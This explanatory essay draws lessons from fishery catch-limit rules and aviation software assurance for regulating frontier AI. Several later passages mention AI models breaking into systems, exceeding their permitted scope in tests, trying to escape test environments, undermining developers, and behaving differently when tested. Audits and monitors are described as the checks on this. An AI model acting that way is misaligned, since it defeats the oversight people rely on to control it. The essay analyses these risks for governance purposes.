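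With a target rate of 0.25, a trigger of 1 million tonnes and a stock of 0.6 million tonnes:

0.25 × 0.6 ÷ 1 = 0.15

The permitted catch falls faster than the stock, because fleets may take a smaller proportion of the fish as the stock shrinks. If boats could catch every fish in the stock and none died naturally, the permitted catch would be about 221,000 tonnes with the stock at the trigger and 84,000 tonnes with the stock at 0.6 million tonnes. The quota of a country with a fifth of the catch would fall from about 44,000 to 17,000 tonnes without a new agreement.

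ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities (2023)* (2024) describes the aim as high long-term yields from stocks that stay productive. The trigger is above the size at which a stock would struggle to reproduce, so the cuts begin before the stock gets that small. But the rule depends on an accurate estimate of the stock. If scientists believed there were 1.2 million tonnes when there were really 0.6 million, the rule would permit a catch of 265,000 tonnes. That is 44 percent of the real stock, compared with the 14 percent it would permit if the estimate were correct. ICES's *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities* sorts stocks into six categories by how much scientists know about them, and the category determines which rule applies.

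### How US councils allow for uncertainty

The regional councils that manage US fisheries start from an overfishing limit, the catch above which they expect a stock to suffer. Since this is an estimate, they reduce it:

catch limit = overfishing limit × exp(sigma × z)

Sigma measures how uncertain the estimate is. z comes from the normal distribution and depends on the chance of overfishing the council accepts. If that chance is 50 percent, z is 0 and there is no reduction. If it is 45 percent, z is about −0.126. The formula assumes that the logarithm of the true limit follows a normal distribution centred on the logarithm of the estimate.

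At a 45 percent chance, a sigma of 0.36 gives a catch limit of 96 percent of the overfishing limit, and a sigma of 1.44 gives 83 percent. The Pacific council, which manages fisheries off the US west coast, used to apply these two values to its best-known and least-known bottom-dwelling fish. It has since raised them. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Agenda Item D.5.a NMFS Report 1* (2019) explains that the new values would produce larger buffers from 2021, especially for stocks that scientists know less about or rarely assess.

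The maximum accepted chance of overfishing is still 45 percent, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026). The draft catch limit for widow rockfish is 93.5 percent of the overfishing limit in 2027 and 93.0 percent in 2028. If the council accepts a 45 percent chance, these figures imply sigmas of about 0.54 and 0.58, so the buffer grows as the last assessment gets older. Pacific sardine had no new assessment for 2026–27, and the council's scientists reused the previous overfishing limit of 4,645 tonnes with a sigma of 2.0 (Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2026). At a 45 percent chance of overfishing, that sigma would set the catch limit at 78 percent of the overfishing limit.

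Fishery councils differ in how much risk they accept. For one class of stocks, the Gulf of Mexico Fishery Management Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019) lists accepted risk levels of 50, 40 and 30 percent.

These are high probabilities of error. If the errors were independent from year to year, a council that accepted a 45 percent chance every year would be almost certain (99.7 percent) to allow overfishing at least once in a decade. It can accept this because one year of slight overfishing rarely does lasting damage, and the next assessment can correct it. The buffers are small for the same reason. With a sigma of 1.44, a council that accepted only a 1 percent chance would have to set the catch at 3.5 percent of the overfishing limit.

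### Testing a rule against rival models

A buffer allows for error in one number, but scientists may also be wrong about how a stock works, such as how fast the fish breed or how many die naturally. Management strategy evaluation is a way to choose a rule without settling those questions:

1. Managers state their goals, such as a 70 percent chance that the stock reaches a certain size by a certain year.
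2. Scientists build rival computer models of the stock, from pessimistic to optimistic.
3. In each simulated year, a model generates the kind of imperfect data that real surveys produce. The candidate rule sets a catch from those data alone, and the model calculates what the catch does to the stock.
4. After many runs, the managers keep a rule that performs acceptably in all the models.

Suppose rule A rebuilds the stock in 95 percent of runs if the fish breed quickly but in only 30 percent if they breed slowly, while rule B succeeds in 80 percent and 72 percent. If the goal is 70 percent, managers should choose B, which meets it in both cases, even if most scientists think the fish breed quickly. The choice still depends on which models the scientists included, and rule B may also fail if the real stock behaves like none of them.

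### Southern bluefin tuna

By 2010, fishing had reduced the spawning biomass of southern bluefin tuna to about 5 percent of its original level. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), whose members include Japan, Australia and Indonesia, had been developing and testing rules for catch limits since 2002. In 2011 it adopted one, the Bali Procedure, which guided catch limits from 2012 to 2020. In *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks*, Hillary, Preece and colleagues (2015) describe it as the first comprehensively tested rule adopted by an international tuna body and present it as an alternative to closing the fishery.

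Its successor, the Cape Town Procedure, has guided limits since 2021. The commission tuned it to give the stock a 50 percent chance of reaching 30 percent of its original level by 2035. Every three years, the rule calculates a new limit:

new limit = old limit × (1 + catch-rate term + adult term) × young-fish multiplier

The catch-rate term uses data from Japanese longline boats. For the adult term, scientists look for parents, offspring and half-siblings among the fish they sample, because close relatives turn up less often in a large population. For the multiplier, they take tissue from two-year-old fish, release the fish and look for the same DNA in later catches.

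Hillary, Preece and Davies (2025), in *Running the Cape Town Procedure for 2025*, give the calculation for 2027–2029. They estimated 1.83 million two-year-olds, which is within the range of 1 to 2.6 million that leaves the multiplier at 1. The adult term was 0.008. The catch-rate index averaged 1.99, well above the 1.42 at which the rule begins to raise the limit:

0.9 × (1.99 ÷ 1.42 − 1) ≈ 0.361

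Together these terms would have raised the limit of 20,647 tonnes by about 7,600. The rule caps each change at 3,000 tonnes, so the result was 23,647 tonnes.

Nearly all the increase came from the catch rates. Without them, the rule would have added about 170 tonnes. The catch-rate index was at its highest since 1969, but Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025), in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, explain why it may be misleading. Japanese boats now fish in fewer places, so a statistical model has to predict catch rates for the rest, and some of those predictions were high.

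To deal with such doubts, the commission's scientists look each year for "exceptional circumstances", meaning data or events outside the range in which they tested the rule. If they find any, they judge how serious they are and whether to override the calculated limit. In 2025 they found one in the young-fish programme, which the commission had cut to save money. CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) strongly recommends restoring the programme so that the commission does not operate outside its own procedure. In 2026 the scientists found another, an unusually high catch rate for 2025. They left the limit unchanged both times, and in 2026 they reasoned that the rising catch rate made the risk to the stock low.

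The stock has recovered well. On a newer measure, which gives more weight to older fish, it rose from 10 percent of its original level in 2009 to 20 percent in 2020 and 28 percent in 2026. CCSBT now expects it to reach the 30 percent target by 2028, seven years early. Reported catches in 2025 were 18,891 tonnes, within the limit. The rule can't have caused all of the recovery, because the stock began to grow before the first limit under the Bali Procedure took effect in 2012.

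Members share the total by percentage. When the total rose 17 percent in 2024, Japan's limit went from 6,197 to 7,247 tonnes and Australia's from 6,238 to 7,295, according to CCSBT. Members still argue about the percentages, as Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025) reports, but the total is not contentious.

### Northern cod

The cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador was once one of the largest in the world, with catches that peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock collapsed in the early 1990s, and Canada imposed a moratorium in 1992.

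Scientists had been assessing the stock throughout. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, argue that optimistic assessments can lead managers to set catch limits too high. They warn particularly against using commercial catch rates to track a stock, because crews go where the fish still gather and their catches can stay high while the total falls. A later study, *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, re-estimated the stock from research surveys alone. It found that catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but it found no evidence that scientists' assumption about how catch rates relate to stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

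The role of fishing is also hard to separate from natural causes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality peaked at a rate of 2.5 around 1992–94, enough to kill about 92 percent of the fish in a year. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. Assessors in the early 1990s also blamed natural deaths, in an analysis that assumed the errors in their survey estimates were independent. Myers and Cadigan (1994) built a statistical model to test that conclusion in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*. A rule tested only against models with steady natural mortality would have protected poorly against a spike like this, whatever its cause.

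Canada lifted the moratorium in 2024, after 32 years. The spawning stock had been stable since 2016, but scientists had revised their methods and the threshold below which they considered the stock critical. In the 2026 assessment, scientists warn that such revisions have tended to improve the stock's apparent status more than the change in biomass alone would justify. The stock has since grown to an estimated 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, and scientists estimate a 70 percent chance that it is in the healthy zone.

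In June 2026, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced that the commercial limit would rise from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, remains concerned about the stock's long-term sustainability. If total removals are about 64,000 tonnes a year, the assessment gives a 44 percent chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, but only a 5 percent chance that it will be critically low.

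### What a moving limit depends on

A moving limit protects a stock only if the data change before the damage is done. Scientists treat tuna aged ten and over as roughly the spawning stock, so a low count of two-year-olds gives the commission about eight years to reduce catches before the shortage reaches the main breeding ages. By contrast, natural mortality in northern cod rose from below 0.4 to 2.5 within a few years.

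Managers also have to apply the rule repeatedly, so that they can correct a bad limit. The tuna commission has used its rules to set six three-year limits, and it reviews the procedure every six years. Finally, managers must be able to reverse their mistakes. The tuna stock nearly tripled in 17 years, but the cod moratorium lasted almost twice as long, so even in a fishery a large error can take away a generation's livelihood.

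### What would a similar rule for AI look like?

An authority could apply the same idea to frontier AI by giving each developer a fixed percentage of the total permitted activity and letting the total depend on safety data. For deployment, it might count the tasks that AI agents carry out and collect three indicators every quarter. The numbers here are invented:

| Indicator | Trigger | Latest reading | Trigger ÷ reading |
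|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents per million tasks | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| Test runs in which a model exceeds its permitted scope | 1% | 1.5% | 0.67 |
| Test attacks that get past safeguards | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.00 |

The rule would multiply the old total by the lowest ratio, so that a good result on one indicator could not offset a bad one on another. If the old total was 900 million tasks:

900 million × 0.67 ≈ 600 million

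A developer with a 30 percent share would drop from 270 million tasks to 180 million. If all three ratios were above 1, the total could rise by at most 10 percent in a quarter.

There would be no cap on cuts. The tuna rule has one, which helps fishing companies but slows the response to bad news. If the number of two-year-olds fell to half the lower bound and the other terms were zero, the formula would cut the 20,647-tonne limit by about 13,300 tonnes. The cap would allow a cut of only 3,000 tonnes unless scientists invoked exceptional circumstances.

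The same ratio could set the size of the largest permitted training run, but the rule suits deployment better because a developer can switch off agents within hours. Lowering the limit next quarter would not remove a dangerous model that the developer has already trained, and someone could still steal it.

The advantages of this rule are that nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and that developers know in advance what will happen if the readings get worse. An authority could also start with crude triggers and improve them, which is more flexible than the tuna commission's six-year reviews. The rule would add regular cuts on top of the reassessments that developers already carry out when a model changes.

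Fixed percentages would, however, penalize careful developers for others' mistakes. If five developers have equal shares and one causes all the incidents, cutting the total limit by a third makes each of them reduce its activity by a third, so the careless developer bears only a fifth of the total reduction. The authority could cut only that developer's limit, but it would need a separate risk estimate for each developer, and those estimates would be very noisy because incidents are rare.

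### When the readings look safe

Incident counts, like commercial catch rates, depend on where people look. Anthropic did not discover its models' April break-ins until July 2026, so a count at the end of June would have been zero. Under the rule, a developer that searched harder would report more incidents and lose part of its allowance. Outside testing could serve the same purpose as research surveys, provided that models behave in tests as they do in use.

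Even accurate readings may not track the risk of catastrophe. Someone trying to make a pathogen does not cause a series of small epidemics first. A filter that stops careless amateurs but not experts would reduce incidents while leaving most of the danger. Abilities can also jump between readings, as they did on the Zero Energy test, and a rule that relied on that test would have allowed growth up to the jump.

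An authority could use simulation to look for these failures. In one model of AI risk, incidents might rise in step with the danger, and the rule would cut activity in time. In another, there might be no incidents until AI systems reached some critical ability. Until then, the total could grow by 10 percent a quarter and more than double in two years. The authority might also include a model in which the next generation of AI is catastrophic regardless of the readings. Only a ban would prevent the catastrophe in that model, but leaving the model out would mean assuming that the danger doesn't exist. Fisheries scientists can reject some models because they fit the record badly, and the record for northern cod goes back to 1954. There is no record of AI catastrophes that could settle which models to keep.

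A larger buffer would not solve this either. In SaferAI's estimate of ransomware damage, the 95th percentile was about 200 times the 5th, which corresponds to a sigma of roughly 1.6. With that sigma, the US formula would let an authority that accepted a 45 percent chance of exceeding the true limit permit 82 percent of its best estimate of that limit. If exceeding the limit could cause a catastrophe and the authority accepted only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, it could permit 0.7 percent. Even that figure depends on the bell curve being accurate far from its centre, where there are almost no data.

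Fisheries managers can accept a 45 percent chance because they expect to be able to correct the catch next year. An AI authority could likewise expect to correct a limit on agents that stray into other companies' systems, since it can count such incidents and developers can withdraw the agents. But it could not expect to do this for a model that helps someone start a pandemic, because the pandemic might be the first evidence that the limit was too high.

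## Can safeguards be allotted when probabilities cannot be measured?

Aviation regulators also face dangers whose probability nobody can calculate. They exclude these from the calculations behind the limit of 10^-9 per flight hour and require specific precautions instead. An authority that cannot measure AI developers' risks could similarly try assigning each developer a set of safeguards rather than a share of T.

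### What aviation leaves out of its numbers

The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of mistakes by crews or mechanics. If an aircraft's safety depends on the crew noticing a failure and responding to it, the manufacturer asks pilots, engineers and other specialists to review the task, and may test it in a simulator. If the crew can recognise the warning and the response does not overload them, the manufacturer can assume in its safety analysis that they succeed. Otherwise it has to change the task or the system.

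The FAA sets no failure-rate limit for some evacuation equipment, such as emergency lighting, because evacuations vary too much for it to define the scenarios a manufacturer would have to analyse. It instead requires certain design features or specific reliability tests. For brakes, it limits the consequence of a failure by requiring that no single failure more than double the aircraft's stopping distance. The FAA considers that safe enough without knowing how often such failures happen.

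The probability of failure from a design mistake is harder to measure, because software does not wear out. A mistake is in every copy from the first flight and has no effect until particular circumstances trigger it. Engineers can find the mistakes in a simple system by testing everything it can do, but a complex system has too many possible states to test all of them. For complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and finished product. The worse the effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be.

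### How software levels work

A development assurance level sets how rigorously a system must be designed and checked, based on how bad a failure would be. DO-178C, the 2011 edition of the aviation software standard, has five levels. Each comes with a list of objectives, such as showing that the code meets its requirements. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

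| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives, but level A requires many more independent checks and more thorough testing. For example, a program might sound an alarm if two sensors both report a fault, or if the pilot presses a button. At level C, the tests have to run every statement in the code, and one test that sets off the alarm might be enough. At level B, they also have to include a case in which the alarm stays silent. At level A, they have to show that each sensor and the button can change the result by itself, which takes four tests, compared with eight to try every combination. For a decision with ten conditions, level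 A requires at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

### Dividing assurance between two parts

Suppose that an aircraft would be lost only if mistakes disabled both its main flight computer and a backup. ARP4754, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, allows the manufacturer to divide the work between them. The 2010 edition, ARP4754A, gives two options:

- build one computer to level A and the other to a lower level, but no lower than C
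- build both to level B

The manufacturer must first show that the two are independent, so that one mistake cannot disable both. A computer that could cause a catastrophe by itself still needs level A. SAE replaced this edition with ARP4754B in December 2023.

This apportions effort rather than risk. The severity of the failure determines the total assurance the manufacturer needs, and nobody has to know how often either computer fails.

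The rule is also stricter than failure rates would suggest. If level C stood for the 10^-5 per flight hour allowed for a major failure, two independent level C computers would both fail during a one-hour flight with a probability of:

10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10

That would be ten times better than the limit for a catastrophic failure, but ARP4754A does not allow two level C computers. The rule is reasonable, because programmers who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program without consulting each other. Across a million tests, several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if failures were independent.

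### Does a higher level mean fewer failures?

The main criticism of these levels is that no data show what failure rate each achieves. DO-178C says that a level does not imply a failure rate, so engineers are not allowed to enter one in a safety calculation. Level A costs more than level C and almost certainly catches more mistakes, but nobody knows whether it catches twice or ten times as many.

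Defenders of the method point to its service record. Suppose that airliners fly 600 million hours without a crash that investigators trace to a coding mistake. By the 3/n rule, all the software on an aircraft together probably causes fewer than 5 such crashes in a billion hours. That is good evidence for aviation's whole approach but weak evidence for the levels themselves, because backups and alert crews also prevent crashes. In 2005, for example, a Boeing 777 climbed steeply after leaving Perth because its software had used data from an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier, but the pilots regained control.

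The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a manufacturer can misjudge the severity of a failure and so meet every objective for the wrong level. The software that pushed the nose down in both crashes did what its specification required, but it relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic.

### Pairing abilities with safeguards

Campos and colleagues propose the nearest equivalent for AI, in which a model whose ability reaches one threshold must have safeguards that reach another. They call the measurements of ability key risk indicators and the measurements of safeguards key control indicators.

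The controls fall into three groups. Containment keeps people from stealing the model and the model from escaping. Deployment controls, such as filters, prevent misuse. Assurance processes provide evidence that a model will not turn against its developer once it is capable enough to get around the other controls.

Campos and colleagues would derive the thresholds from a risk tolerance, but an authority without reliable estimates could choose them by judgment, as aviation does with its levels. An inspector could still check whether a model had the security required for its test score, although nobody could say how much risk remained.

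By 2025, twelve companies had published policies built on a similar idea, according to METR. The table gives examples from three of them and from the EU's Code of Practice. The Anthropic entry comes from its May 2025 policy, but the company has kept those safeguards. The OpenAI entry comes from its April 2025 framework, which the company began rewriting in August 2026. The Google DeepMind entry dates from September 2025.

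| Framework | What triggers the duty | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could greatly help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Resist persistent attempts at misuse, and protect the weights from most criminals and terrorists |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous | Have sufficient safeguards before release |
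| OpenAI, "Critical" | A model could open new routes to severe harm | Have safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Meet a recommended security level, and make a safety case before release |
| EU Code of Practice | A model reaches a risk tier that its developer has defined | Apply suitable safeguards, and secure the model against attackers the developer has named |

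These policies resemble software levels, but each developer writes its own thresholds and largely decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. Boeing could not have rewritten DO-178C by itself, whereas Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company changed two of its own thresholds in 2026, for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

Developers also find it hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build, not on those it had. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated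 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, almost four months before the announcement, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

### Should every developer have the same duties?

An authority could avoid disputes over thresholds by giving every developer the same duties. Suppose that nine developers each have a risk of 10^-5 a year and a tenth has a risk of 10^-3, for a total of 1.09 × 10^-3. If a uniform duty halves everyone's risk, the total falls to 5.45 × 10^-4. If the authority instead requires only the tenth developer to cut its risk to a tenth, the total falls further:

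10^-4 + 9 × 10^-5 = 1.9 × 10^-4

Graded duties are therefore better if the authority can tell which developer is dangerous. If it imposes the strict duty on one of the other nine by mistake, the total barely changes, at 1.08 × 10^-3. A sensible scheme would combine minimum duties for everyone with stricter duties above a threshold, so that a mistake does not leave the most dangerous developer with no duties.

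The developer's size is the easiest basis for grading, because accountants already measure revenue. California uses revenue to exempt smaller companies from most of the duties it imposes. This spares start-ups a lot of paperwork, but a small company that adapts a published model for biology could be more dangerous than a large one that sells a customer-service chatbot.

OpenAI prefers grading by capability. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, asks Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability. According to InfoCom, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit. For the first such limit, OpenAI suggests judging safeguards by how well people can monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring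 gets harder as models improve. The company argues that common standards would keep careless developers from gaining an advantage over careful ones, but it does not say how to enforce them.

OpenAI has applied graded duties to itself. In August 2026, it required its strictest security for cyber work and for all work involving its Astra models, which it thought might have reached the Critical level in hacking. Many projects stayed paused until staff could move them to systems that met the standard. Required safeguards are useful partly because a developer that cannot meet them has to wait, even if nobody knows how large the risk is.

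Rules that take effect at release would miss much of this work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the EU, applies only in some cases to models used inside the company. The law that Dario Amodei proposed in November would go further. Developers would have to assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security before training it or using it internally, and regulators could block either step (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

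### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has to explain why the safeguards are enough, which a checklist does not. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sets out several arguments a developer could make. The developer could show that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. For a more capable model, it could show that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe or that the model would not use its abilities to cause one. The paper also warns that the method was at an early stage.

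On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for good results. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal it was working towards, and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

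The guidelines cover how developers train a model to behave as intended, how they contain it and how they monitor it. A news report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps and gives a separate view of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review both. They include the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the run.
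4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.
5. If the company discovers something that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, it starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to customers.

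The dissenting report addresses the known risk that the people preparing a safety case will assume the system is safe. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that mattered. An assigned critic makes such mistakes less likely, but at OpenAI the critic and everyone with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model.

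Safety cases also do not replace estimates of risk. Touzet and colleagues point out that they do not try to cover every scenario or to calculate likelihood and severity, and recommend that risk models supply evidence for them. Anthropic's risk report shows the difficulty. It argues that severe, pervasive misalignment it has failed to detect is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. One reader might take these phrases to mean 1 percent and 80 percent:

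0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002

Another might take them to mean 5 percent and 60 percent:

0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02

The second figure is ten times the first, although both readers accept the same argument. Either figure would far exceed a share of 10^-4 a year, but an authority could not use them to reject the argument, because Anthropic does not present it as a yearly probability.

### What an auditor can check

Required safeguards are much easier to audit than risk estimates. An auditor can send a false alert to see whether anyone responds, try to get past a filter, or check that nobody has altered the records of what a model did.

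OpenAI has begun to let outsiders do some of this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes the company's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess training and internal use, as a complement to its safety cases. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developer, that tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not tried it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

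These claims are precise enough that a single counterexample could refute three of them. But failing to find one would not prove them, because a clean record proves little about rare events. OpenAI may also remove confidential evidence from the reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi thinks the assessors are well chosen but that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise to give them the same access as employees.

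Auditors are also better at checking whether a safeguard works as described than whether it is enough. Decades of flights have shown whether aircraft safeguards are enough, but AI safeguards have no comparable record.

### Nothing limits the total

If the required safeguards leave each developer with a risk of r, n developers could bring the total to n × r, which may exceed T even if they all comply. An authority could limit the number of developers or tighten the standard as more arrived, but without knowing r it could not work out how many to allow or how much to tighten it.

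Common standards also encourage developers to buy the same safeguards, so a single flaw could expose all of those developers at once. Mathur reports that Anthropic, by contrast, is replacing outside software with its own versions, which Claude is helping to write. That reduces Anthropic's exposure to flaws it shares with the rest of the industry, but a mistake that Claude tends to make could now appear in many of Anthropic's systems.

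The division rule in ARP4754A suggests a better requirement. To guard against a model helping with biological weapons, an authority could require either one safeguard built to the highest standard and a second built to a lower one, or two built to the standard in between, as long as the two fail for different reasons. A filter on the model's answers and an identity check on customers would be a reasonable pair, because wording that gets past the filter would not help a customer pass the identity check. A filter and a model trained to refuse would be a weaker pair, because the same wording might get past both.

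OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. It says the Hugging Face attack showed why it should not rely on isolation alone to contain its most capable models. It now monitors all internal uses in which models can operate tools, and it has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of their test environments. These tests should find many weaknesses, but a later model may find an escape route that the testing models missed.

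### Are firm guarantees possible?

Touzet and colleagues argue for using required safeguards and risk estimates together. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the remaining risk. Aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures is one such guarantee.

A true guarantee would simplify apportionment. If a safeguard reduced one pathway's risk to exactly zero, that pathway would add nothing to the total regardless of the number of developers, so the authority would not need to divide T for it.

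Nobody can yet provide such a guarantee for a frontier model. Engineers can prove that a short program never sends a message without permission, because they can follow every step it could take. They do not understand how a frontier model works well enough to do the same. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI systems with parts that engineers can prove are safe. This is a good long-term aim, but it does not help an authority that has to decide about a model this year.

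An authority could demand guarantees about a model's surroundings sooner. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it cuts off the whole computing cluster from the internet as well as each model's test environment. Physically disconnecting a machine from the internet provides a stronger guarantee than a software barrier, because the software may contain unknown flaws. Amodei says Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and he considers that number typical of the industry.

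Even perfect isolation would protect only against what a model does during training. Once the model is on sale, customers need access to it, and a scientist who reads its answers on an isolated computer can still use them in a laboratory.
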